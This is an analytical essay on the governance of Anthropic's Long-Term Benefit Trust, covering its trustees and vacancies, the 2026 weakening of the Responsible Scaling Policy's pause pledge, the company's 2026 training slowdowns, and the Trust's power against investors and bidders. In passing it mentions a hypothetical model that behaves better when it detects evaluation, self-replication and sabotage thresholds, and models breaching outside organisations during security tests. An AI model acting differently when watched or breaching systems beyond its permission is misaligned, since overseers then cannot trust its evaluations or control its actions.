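Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and do not share in its profits. When Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic said it pays trustees "only for their time and service" but did not say how much. The amount matters because a large fee would give trustees a reason to want another year in the role.

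It is unclear how far the rule against a financial stake extends. Once broad US index funds add Anthropic's shares, anyone with retirement savings in one will own a tiny stake in the company, and a strict reading would make trustees sell such funds. A ban on personal holdings also wouldn't cover gifts to a trustee's employer. Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their equity to charitable causes, its Public Benefit Fund may give to charities, and several trustees have run charities. When announcing new trustees, Anthropic has listed their other posts and mentioned no ties to its investors.

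The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* in early October that the unpublished Trust Agreement could contain other conditions on who becomes a trustee. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. Anthropic filed its public prospectus four days after that.

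### The nine trustees

| Trustee | Background | Start | End | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher, founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 | To become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
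| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, later head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, both charities | 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | 2023 | In office | |
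| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | In office | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice, president of the Carnegie Endowment | January 2026 | August 2026 | To become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | In office | |
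| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science | October 2026 | In office | |

"In office" means serving on 21 October 2026. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed the members on that date and reported that one seat was still open.

### Empty seats

The original five trustees served together only until December 2023. For the next 34 months the Trust always had at least one vacancy, and on average about a third of its seats were empty.

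| Period | Trustees in office | Empty seats |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4 | 1 |
| April 2024 to June 2025 | 3 | 2 |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | 4 | 1 |
| January to July 2026 | 3 | 2 |
| July to August 2026 | 4 | 1 |
| August to October 2026 | 3 | 2 |
| From 21 October 2026 | 4 | 1 |

In 2024 Anthropic said that the trustees would replace Matheny and Christiano "in due course". The first new trustee joined eighteen months after Matheny left. Zach Stein-Perlman, an outsider who followed Anthropic's governance closely, learned of Matheny's departure only around the end of May 2024, five months after it happened.

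Investors are unlikely to have voted to shrink the Trust, a possibility one commenter raised when it was down to three members in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, citing Bloomberg, reported in July that Anthropic planned to add a fifth trustee, and according to Financial Express the revised prospectus still provides for five.

Two of the gaps came at important moments. When the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, it had three trustees, all from charities. It had three again in September 2026, when Anthropic asked stockholders to approve the founders' special share, and Bernanke had been a trustee for only two months. A full Trust would have had more people to do the work, though nobody can know whether it would have filled the board seats sooner or objected to the founders' share.

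How a vacancy would affect a pause depends on the voting rule. With three trustees in office, two could act if the Trust Agreement requires a majority of sitting trustees, and a small Trust might move faster than a full one. If it requires a majority of all five seats, all three would have to agree.

### Has the Trust lost its AI safety expertise?

Critics say that the Trust's expertise has moved from AI safety towards national security, law and economics. They are right about the move away from AI safety. Christiano specialized in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and no later trustee has made a career in the field. Stein-Perlman counted Matheny as a second AI safety expert, though Matheny's post at RAND was in policy research. Whether or not Matheny is counted, the Trust had no AI safety experts left by April 2024, less than a year after it was created.

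The rest of the claim is less accurate. Expertise in national security has hardly grown, because Fontaine took over a role that Matheny had filled. The Trust gained a lawyer when Cuéllar joined in January 2026 and lost him seven months later. It has had one economist. The larger change is the drop in charity executives, from three of the five seats in 2023 to one of the four filled seats in October 2026. The newcomers have mostly come from government, think tanks and universities.

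A trustee's job title is also a poor guide to how worried they are about AI. A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* noted that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. An economist who takes that argument seriously might vote for a pause sooner than an AI researcher who trusts the company's tests. Cuéllar co-led a 2025 study that informed a California law protecting AI whistleblowers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, and has written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when models give different answers to the same question.

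Even so, Anthropic wrote on the cover of its October 2026 prospectus that it intended the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees at the time were a health charity executive, a security policy expert, an economist and a physicist.

One reply is that the Trust's main power is to elect directors, so it needs good judges of people more than it needs researchers. If trustees choose well, the directors can supply the technical knowledge. Shah seemed to have this in mind when he welcomed Bernanke and said the Trust looks for "expertise, independence, and sound judgment." The Federal Reserve supervises banks that know far more about their own books than it does, and trustees are in a similar position with Anthropic. Bernanke also had to make large decisions in a crisis before he had all the facts.

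So far the trustees have not chosen directors of that kind, even counting Chris Liddell, whom loops identified by elimination as the holder of the fourth Trust seat. Anthropic has also given the trustees work beyond electing directors, such as approving the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports.

The gap would matter most while a model was being trained. Suppose a test in February 2027 suggests that a new model behaves better when it detects that it is being evaluated, and the managers blame a flaw in the test. Christiano could have asked for the transcripts and proposed a follow-up experiment. The current trustees would have to accept the managers' explanation or find an outside expert they trusted, and training would continue meanwhile. The reply about broad judgement therefore works well as a defence of how the trustees elect directors, but poorly as a defence of their ability to recognise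 when a pause is needed.

### Would trustees oppose the company?

Anthropic's trustees come up for renewal every year. Some people worry that this, together with the company's right to a hearing, makes them reluctant to oppose the company. Governors of the Federal Reserve, by contrast, serve for up to fourteen years, partly so that a president who dislikes their decisions cannot quickly replace them.

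The comparison with the Federal Reserve is imperfect because a president nominates its governors, while the trustees elect one another. A trustee's seat therefore depends more on the other trustees than on Amodei. They could decline to renew a lone dissenter after a year, but a majority that wanted a pause would control its own renewals.

An evenly divided Trust would be more exposed. Suppose in the dispute over a training run early in 2027, Fontaine and Bernanke want a halt, and Shah and Stubbs do not. If terms run from the date of appointment, Fontaine's ends in June. Unless he can vote on his own renewal, Shah and Stubbs could outvote Bernanke and end Fontaine's membership. The trustees could also try to break the tie by filling the fifth seat, but they would have to consult Amodei about the candidates while arguing with him about the model.

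Past departures offer little evidence of whether trustees are willing to object to management. None of the five trustees who left gave disagreement with the company as a reason. Anthropic announced only that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms", which could mean that they did not want another year or that their colleagues did not re-elect them. Both praised Anthropic's leaders, but in a company announcement, where criticism would have been surprising. There is no public record of the trustees opposing management, but that doesn't show whether they agreed with it or were reluctant to object.

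The main reply to the worry is that trustees have no stock to lose. A long halt in training could cost the founders and employees billions of dollars on paper, but it would cost a trustee nothing. Most trustees also have little need of the post. Stubbs is a Harvard professor, and Bernanke has a Nobel Prize and has already run a central bank. Trustees like these could resign in protest without losing much, and their resignations could do Anthropic real harm. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) calls Bernanke a heavyweight for a structure that critics still question. If he resigned over an unsafe model, it would be front-page news just when the company needed investors' confidence.

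Cuéllar's departure weakens this reply. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that he had left the Trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, and he now reports to Daniela Amodei. The rule against a financial stake covers trustees while they serve. Anthropic did not mention a waiting period before a former trustee can take a salary from it, and its employees commonly own stock. A trustee who hopes for such a job has something to lose by opposing management.

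Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company. He had a position at Stanford to return to, and Anthropic had obvious reasons to want his long experience in government. But Anthropic did not say when it first discussed the job with him, or whether he stepped back from the Trust's work after that. US federal officials must generally withdraw from matters that affect a company while they are negotiating for a job there. Cuéllar was one of only three trustees when the Trust elected Bernanke in July, and he presumably voted on that appointment a few weeks before he joined Anthropic's management.

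Matheny had applied a stricter standard in 2023, when he gave up his seat because RAND's policy work might later conflict with it. The ban on owning stock would be a strong protection if trustees followed his example, but the published rules leave that choice to each trustee.

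## What pause commitment is there for the Trust to enforce?

Trustees willing to oppose management would have an easier case if they could show that Anthropic was breaking a promise. Until February 2026, they could cite the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic then replaced that pledge with narrower promises that depend on how close and how careful its rivals are. It still slowed down several times in 2026, but its managers appear to have chosen each delay, and it is hard to find a clause that required any of them.

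### The pledge before 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It was built on AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Once a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to adopt the next set. In its announcement, also posted to a discussion forum as *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than it could meet the safety requirements. The policy therefore required a pause in that case without a new debate about whether stopping was wise.

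The rule was clearest for the nearest dangers. Anthropic later wrote that it had deliberately left the fourth safety level and above largely undefined. Before the 2026 rewrite, one critic complained in *What could be more topical on the EAF* that the company had never explained how it would decide to halt.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment but loosened the rules around it. Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required its staff to argue that a model was still far from a dangerous threshold. It lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also downgraded one trigger, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, to a "checkpoint" that required more testing but no longer required stricter safeguards.

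Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before 2026, took effect on 14 May 2025. It described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". It also removed the requirement that the third-level security standard protect against sophisticated insiders, in the same month that Anthropic first applied third-level safeguards.

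Under this wording, a trustee who wanted a pause needed to establish that a model had crossed a threshold and that the matching safeguards were missing. If both were true, further training broke the policy, and the managers would have had to explain themselves.

### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and separated what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, states of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors.

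| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and to delay until it does | Does not apply if even one such competitor falls short |
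| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it | No duty to delay |

The first two situations leave a large gap between them. If several companies are close together and one has poor safeguards, Anthropic has made no promise to delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the present in roughly those terms. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

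Both promises to delay also depend on the term "highly capable". A model qualifies if it meets either of two tests in the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The first is that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, compared with the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before comes close to meeting the second test, but the policy also requires that the trend seem likely to produce still more acceleration. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who interprets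 the policy, would have a lot of room to conclude that a given model did not qualify.

Version 3.1, from 2 April, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even if nothing in the appendix applied. Anthropic called this a clarification of a freedom it already had. Trustees can quote this sentence, but managers who briefly considered a pause and decided against it would have complied.

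In the dispute imagined earlier, the trustees think a training run in early 2027 has inadequate safeguards. In 2025 they could have argued that such a run violated the policy. Now they would first have to persuade the company that the model was highly capable, and then show either that no rival was close or that every close rival had strong precautions. If they showed that no rival was close, Amodei could end the delay as soon as he believed Anthropic had lost its lead.

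The policy's recommendations for the industry give the trustees a better argument. They set out what any developer should be able to demonstrate for each danger. For a model that can automate AI research, a developer should show that even state-backed hackers could not steal and misuse it, and that its own staff, up to the chief executive, could not secretly turn it to catastrophic use. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports must discuss whether the company thinks it meets the relevant recommendations. Trustees could therefore confront managers with a standard the company wrote and its own admission of falling short, but they could not call the shortfall a breach.

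The trustees have only one right to withhold consent, which covers Risk Reports that rely on comparisons with competitors. This is almost exactly the situation for which Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. A rule once required the company to stop, but now it needs the trustees' consent, which they may refuse for any reason consistent with the Trust's purpose. That right could be more useful to a determined group of trustees than the old wording, provided the Responsible Scaling Officer agrees that it applies.

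### Who can change the wording

The board approves changes to the policy "in consultation with" the Trust, so the trustees must be consulted on changes to the pause clauses but don't get a vote. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences, but it doesn't have to publish the trustees' views.

Very little is public about the trustees' part in version 3.0. Anthropic explained the rewrite in a long post that did not mention the Trust. If the consultation rule already applied, Anthropic should have consulted the trustees, but nobody outside knows when it did, what they said or whether the draft changed as a result. The Trust had only three members that February, one of whom had joined the month before, and Chris Liddell had been on the board for eleven days.

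The person who led the work on the change wrote in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they had pushed for it for about a year. That period covers most of 2025, when Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson were still trustees.

Nine weeks after the rewrite, version 3.2 gave the trustees the right to briefings and a say over outside reviewers. Anthropic did not say whether the trustees had asked for these rights. They could plausibly have done so in return for accepting a weaker pledge, but that is only a guess.

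In principle the trustees could get the old pledge back by asking each candidate for a Class T seat whether they would restore the 2025 wording, and electing those who would. The policy provides for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose amendments, but a board majority could instruct them to do so or pass its own resolution, because the whole policy is voluntary and the board can set it aside. For the same reason, another board could remove the pledge again at its next meeting.

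Legislation has not provided a substitute. California and New York have begun to require AI developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risk, and Anthropic complies through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, whose list of criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces, says this framework is weaker than the scaling policy and contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

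### Why Anthropic dropped the unilateral pledge

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones stop, they lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the careless ones set the pace. The company wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

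Anthropic gave three more reasons in its February post. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so long that newer models had appeared by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and Washington was more interested in competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to put the higher levels' safeguards in place alone. For example, the company cited a RAND Corporation study that judged security good enough to stop the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but preferred to admit the problem.

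Of these reasons, only the last really counts against the pledge. Ambiguous tests are a reason to write better thresholds, or to apply the safeguards whenever there is doubt, as Anthropic says it had been doing. But if no company can build the required safeguards alone, a promise to stop without them becomes a promise to stop indefinitely while others continue. People who supported the old policy because it might stop Anthropic would reply that this was its purpose.

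On 10 February, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the policy's threshold for AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. The rewritten policy took effect two weeks later. The company says it wanted to act before it reached the higher levels. It did, but only just, and so avoided finding out whether it would have kept its promise.

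In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its main author argued that the pledge had never been as firm as people thought. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and the text had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on another copy of the post disputed this history, saying that Anthropic employees had told them the policy might be revised as the company learned more, but never that it applied only if competitors adopted it too. The commenter argued that the policy could have stated this condition if it had existed all along, and called the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive".

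The commenter has the stronger argument about how readers reasonably understood the pledge. The author is right about the legal position, which was always the pledge's weakness for the Trust, because the trustees could never have stopped the board from rewriting it.

Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* objected to the effect on the industry, describing a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development and so give every company another reason to weaken its commitments. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, argued that the policy had always focused on distant catastrophes at the expense of present harms, and that Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

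### The statement of 18 November 2026

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the most prominent attack, the MisAnthropic Statement, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* quotes the statement as saying, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The signatories accuse the company of using its reputation for caution to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its commitments. They also object that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while competing to achieve it first.

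More than 1,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety published *AISN #86*, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development, also signed. So did co-founders of xAI, an Anthropic competitor, and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

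A list of signatories like this is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but poor evidence for a pause, because people who want AI to go faster could sign alongside people who want it to stop. Exame also notes that the letter criticizes the company's conduct and does not test its models. The complaint centers on the February rewrite, and the signatories are correct on that point, since Anthropic does not deny that it withdrew the unilateral pledge.

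The Center's summary of its charges does not mention the Trust, but one of its claims bears on the trustees. The Center argues that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are nearly its only funders, so researchers hesitate to criticise the company. "Only" is surely an exaggeration, but if the claim is even partly true, the trustees would have trouble filling their vacant seat with an AI safety expert who has no reason to want Anthropic's goodwill.

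Anthropic still cites the policy as part of its defense when critics accuse it of recklessness, as it did in September 2026 after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about the company. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the policy as setting out when to slow development, which it does in the two situations described above.

### The slowdowns of 2026

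Anthropic's actual conduct has been more cautious than its commitments. It delayed or halted work on at least three occasions in 2026.

The longest delay was to the public release of Claude Mythos, the model with unusual hacking skills. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He presented this as the company's decision. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list involved real sacrifices, but thinks other considerations, some of which the public cannot see, forced several of those choices.

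By Amodei's dating, the delay therefore began in the month Anthropic abandoned its pledge. His supporters can say that the company didn't need the pledge to hold a model back. The current policy sets thresholds for four dangers: two grades of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. Skill at cyberattacks is not among them, so a trustee who had wanted Mythos withheld against management's wishes would have had no threshold to cite.

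This is the only one of the three slowdowns for which anyone has given the Trust some credit. Stavros Gadinis did so in a remark to NPR about agreement between the Trust and the founders, but this was his interpretation, and he did not claim to know that the trustees had asked for the delay.

The summer halts followed the disclosure that Anthropic's models had breached outside organisations during security tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for several weeks. The second halt was a pause in training in the strict sense, but only for one category of training. Anthropic reported both halts as its own decisions, and no known public account credits the trustees.

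The third slowdown delayed an entire model. Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a new frontier model by more than a month. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), it wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. On 30 November Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, and had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, he used "we" for the people who decided and did not mention the Trust.

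Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see pretraining begin, and that the company alone judges when the work is good enough to proceed. The newsletter still believes that something in the schedule moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The trustees are in a better position than other outsiders because their agreement with the company lets them ask for the original schedule, the new standard and the evidence that the model's safeguards meet it. If they asked in December, they would have a concrete test to hold managers to in January, though Amodei would have chosen that test and could change it.

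Anthropic announced two smaller measures at the same time. It was holding back the general release of some newer models until its misuse filters improved, although it had released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. It also will not use a model that advances the frontier for research into making future models more capable for 14 days after training it. This is the first of its 2026 measures to limit internal use, which seems to drive much of the company's acceleration. Safety, alignment and security work are exempt, and the company decides what counts. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic is also using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up better protected computing systems.

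### Slowing down alone or together

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Hindustan Times reports a further warning that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. A company has to disclose such risks, so the warnings don't show that Anthropic is unwilling to bear them. But Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would join a wider slowdown only if its rivals did.

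Anthropic has held this position since at least June. Three days after submitting its draft prospectus, it published *When AI Builds Itself*, which recommended preserving "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that other developers around the world would have to agree to a pause and someone would have to enforce it. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse.

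Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators access like that of employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and by late November it had begun working with such evaluators.

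Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went a little further. He proposed legislation with five elements, including a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and described Anthropic's recent delays as first steps towards following it voluntarily. Anthropic wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, Tech Trenches reports, but its own delay, adopted without its rivals, is 14 days.

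This rests on what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", the idea that a leading company can push others to copy its safety practices. He concedes in a footnote that a company that is behind can still do this to some extent. Mowshowitz argues from this concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the strategy is a weak reason for staying in front, particularly since he considers the best current practice "woefully inadequate". A trustee who wanted a pause of several months could use the same argument against the usual objection that the company would lose its influence along with its lead.

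Some of this may become firmer. Amodei hopes to formalise the new measures over time, and Anthropic promises in a roadmap of 19 October to produce a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework sounds more like advice to governments than a rule for the company. If Anthropic wrote the 14-day wait or the new pretraining standard into its scaling policy, the trustees could cite a clause that did not depend on competitors.

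For now, the broadest promise is one sentence in the November essay. Amodei writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He gives no test for that belief. If trustees lost confidence before he did, they could quote the sentence, but they would still need four directors to agree.

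## Could the Trust protect a pause the company had chosen?

The trustees would have an easier task if the company had already stopped. Suppose that in January 2027, when Anthropic is due to start the pretraining run it postponed, the founders and all the directors decide to wait until July because they doubt they can secure the model. The share price falls, and investors, suppliers, employees and officials press for an earlier start. As long as the founders stand by their decision, their votes, Delaware law and the company's cash already protect the pause, and the Trust adds little. The Trust would matter much more if the founders changed their minds.

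### Votes and takeover bids

Public stockholders could not vote down the pause. The founders' Class F share decides general votes, including the election of three directors, and the Trust elects the other four. Stockholders could propose a resolution asking the board to resume training, but such resolutions are normally advisory, and the founders could defeat it. Index funds cannot sell in protest, so they would have the most reason to vote. The research firm Intropic expects them to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of 2026, according to Khaleej Times, but that would give them only about 2% of the general vote.

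Either special share alone would keep public stockholders from taking over the board, because the founders could elect all seven directors if there were no Trust, and public stockholders could elect only three if there were no Class F. The founders can also use Class F to approve a proposal, which the Trust cannot do with its share. If Anthropic needed stockholders' consent to sell a large block of new shares during the halt, the founders could give it on their own.

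Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, states on its cover that the company is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Besides the exemption that allowed Daniela Amodei to sit on the nominating committee, the status frees Anthropic from needing a majority of independent directors or an independent committee to set executives' pay. Unhappy investors often complain to independent committees. Amodei's seat would help protect a pause while she supported it, but it would also help her resume training if she wanted to.

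A lower share price might also attract a buyer who planned to restart the run. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), so a bid 30% above that price would cost about $1.7 trillion. Even a bidder who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general vote and could not replace any director. The board could reject a merger, and public benefit status would make it safer for the directors to turn down a generous price.

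A buyer would do better to negotiate with the founders. They own about 10% of the company, a stake worth almost $150 billion at the offer price, so a large premium would give them a personal reason to consider selling. If four of them agreed, Class F would no longer be an obstacle, but the Trust still would, because the board must approve a merger before stockholders vote on it, and the trustees choose most of the board. The trustees also own no shares that a buyer could pay them for.

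### Stockholder lawsuits

A stockholder could sue instead, and the listing has made that much easier. Section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law limits who can sue over the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance profit against other interests. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At the first-day close, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $26 billion, while $2 million would buy about 20,600 shares, which a wealthy individual could afford. New York City's pension funds could meet the $2 million threshold with less than a third of the $7 million exposure they had before the listing, if they held the shares directly.

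A stockholder suit over the pause would be hard to win. Section 365, which creates the balancing duty, treats directors as having met it if their decision was informed and disinterested and someone of sound business judgement could approve it. To show that they were informed, Anthropic's directors could produce the security tests, the arguments for going ahead and an estimate of the lost revenue. Under the same section, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in the balancing decision, and a pause that lowers the value of the directors' own shares is poor evidence of self-dealing.

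Directors of an ordinary company could probably also defend a six-month halt by arguing that a stolen model or a disaster would cost stockholders more than the delay. Public benefit status matters most if the directors admit that the halt will never pay for itself, because they could then justify it by the interests of the people the model might harm.

The Trust does little to strengthen this defence. It has appointed several outside directors, and independent directors can more easily ask a court to dismiss a suit that a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, but stockholders at other companies elect such directors too.

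Investors could also sue under federal securities law, which sets no minimum holding, if Anthropic had misled them. Anthropic's draft prospectus makes this harder. In it, the company warned of decisions that could hurt its own finances, as The Straits Times reported, and said that voting shareholders might find it difficult to replace directors and managers, as Jarvis (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Someone who bought shares after reading this could hardly claim to be surprised by a halt for safety reasons. A buyer would have a better case if managers had promised a January start after privately deciding to wait.

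Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that public benefit status could lead some investors to pay less for the shares from the beginning. The price would then already reflect part of the cost of a halt. But the warnings do not show how managers will behave once a halt becomes expensive. Sharma's *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

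### What six months would cost

Anthropic has committed to spending several times more on computing than it has in cash. When the first public prospectus came out, Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cited a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, including conditional deals. Anthropic reported a total of $895.4 billion a week later, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) put the latest figure at $900.9 billion.

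These totals include payments due through 2045. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports how much of the $895.4 billion is due sooner. The new money in the table is an estimate before fees. It combines the proceeds from the 956 million shares Anthropic sold at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026) with $26 billion from a private sale to suppliers and other partners.

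| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Commitments due in the year after 30 September 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| Commitments due by the end of 2030 | $447.5 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026 | $131.8 billion |
| New money from the listing and private sale | About $105 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.57 billion |
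| Annual revenue at October's rate | About $81 billion |

A six-month halt would not threaten Anthropic's survival, even if customers paid nothing from January to July. Operating costs at the third quarter's rate would come to about $35 billion, and half of the year's commitments would add another $35 billion, although this counts some computing twice. The $70 billion total is about half the cash Anthropic had before the listing. Customers would in fact keep paying for existing models, and Anthropic could keep releasing versions of models it had already trained.

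A halt could even save some money, because some of the machines intended for the new training run could serve customers instead. In the third quarter, customers wanted more computing than Anthropic had booked. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), the company bought $5 billion of extra capacity on short-term contracts, at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term ones.

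The larger risk is to growth. If the $447.5 billion includes the first year's payments, Anthropic will owe an average of about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, which is more than its annual revenue at October's rate. Anthropic signed these contracts expecting to grow, and it could cancel little of what it owes if it didn't. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that about 80% of an earlier, smaller total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. If revenue stopped growing, these payments alone would exceed it by about $35 billion a year. Anthropic has enough cash to cover that for several years, but it would also have salaries and other costs to pay. The commitments are therefore a much stronger argument against a halt of several years than against one of six months.

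### Suppliers and partners

Anthropic's suppliers could press for an early restart even without a vote on the board. Much of their power comes from their contracts. Since March 2026 Anthropic has had the right to cover some lease payments by issuing the chip company Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), which relays a Fortune report, the notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price.

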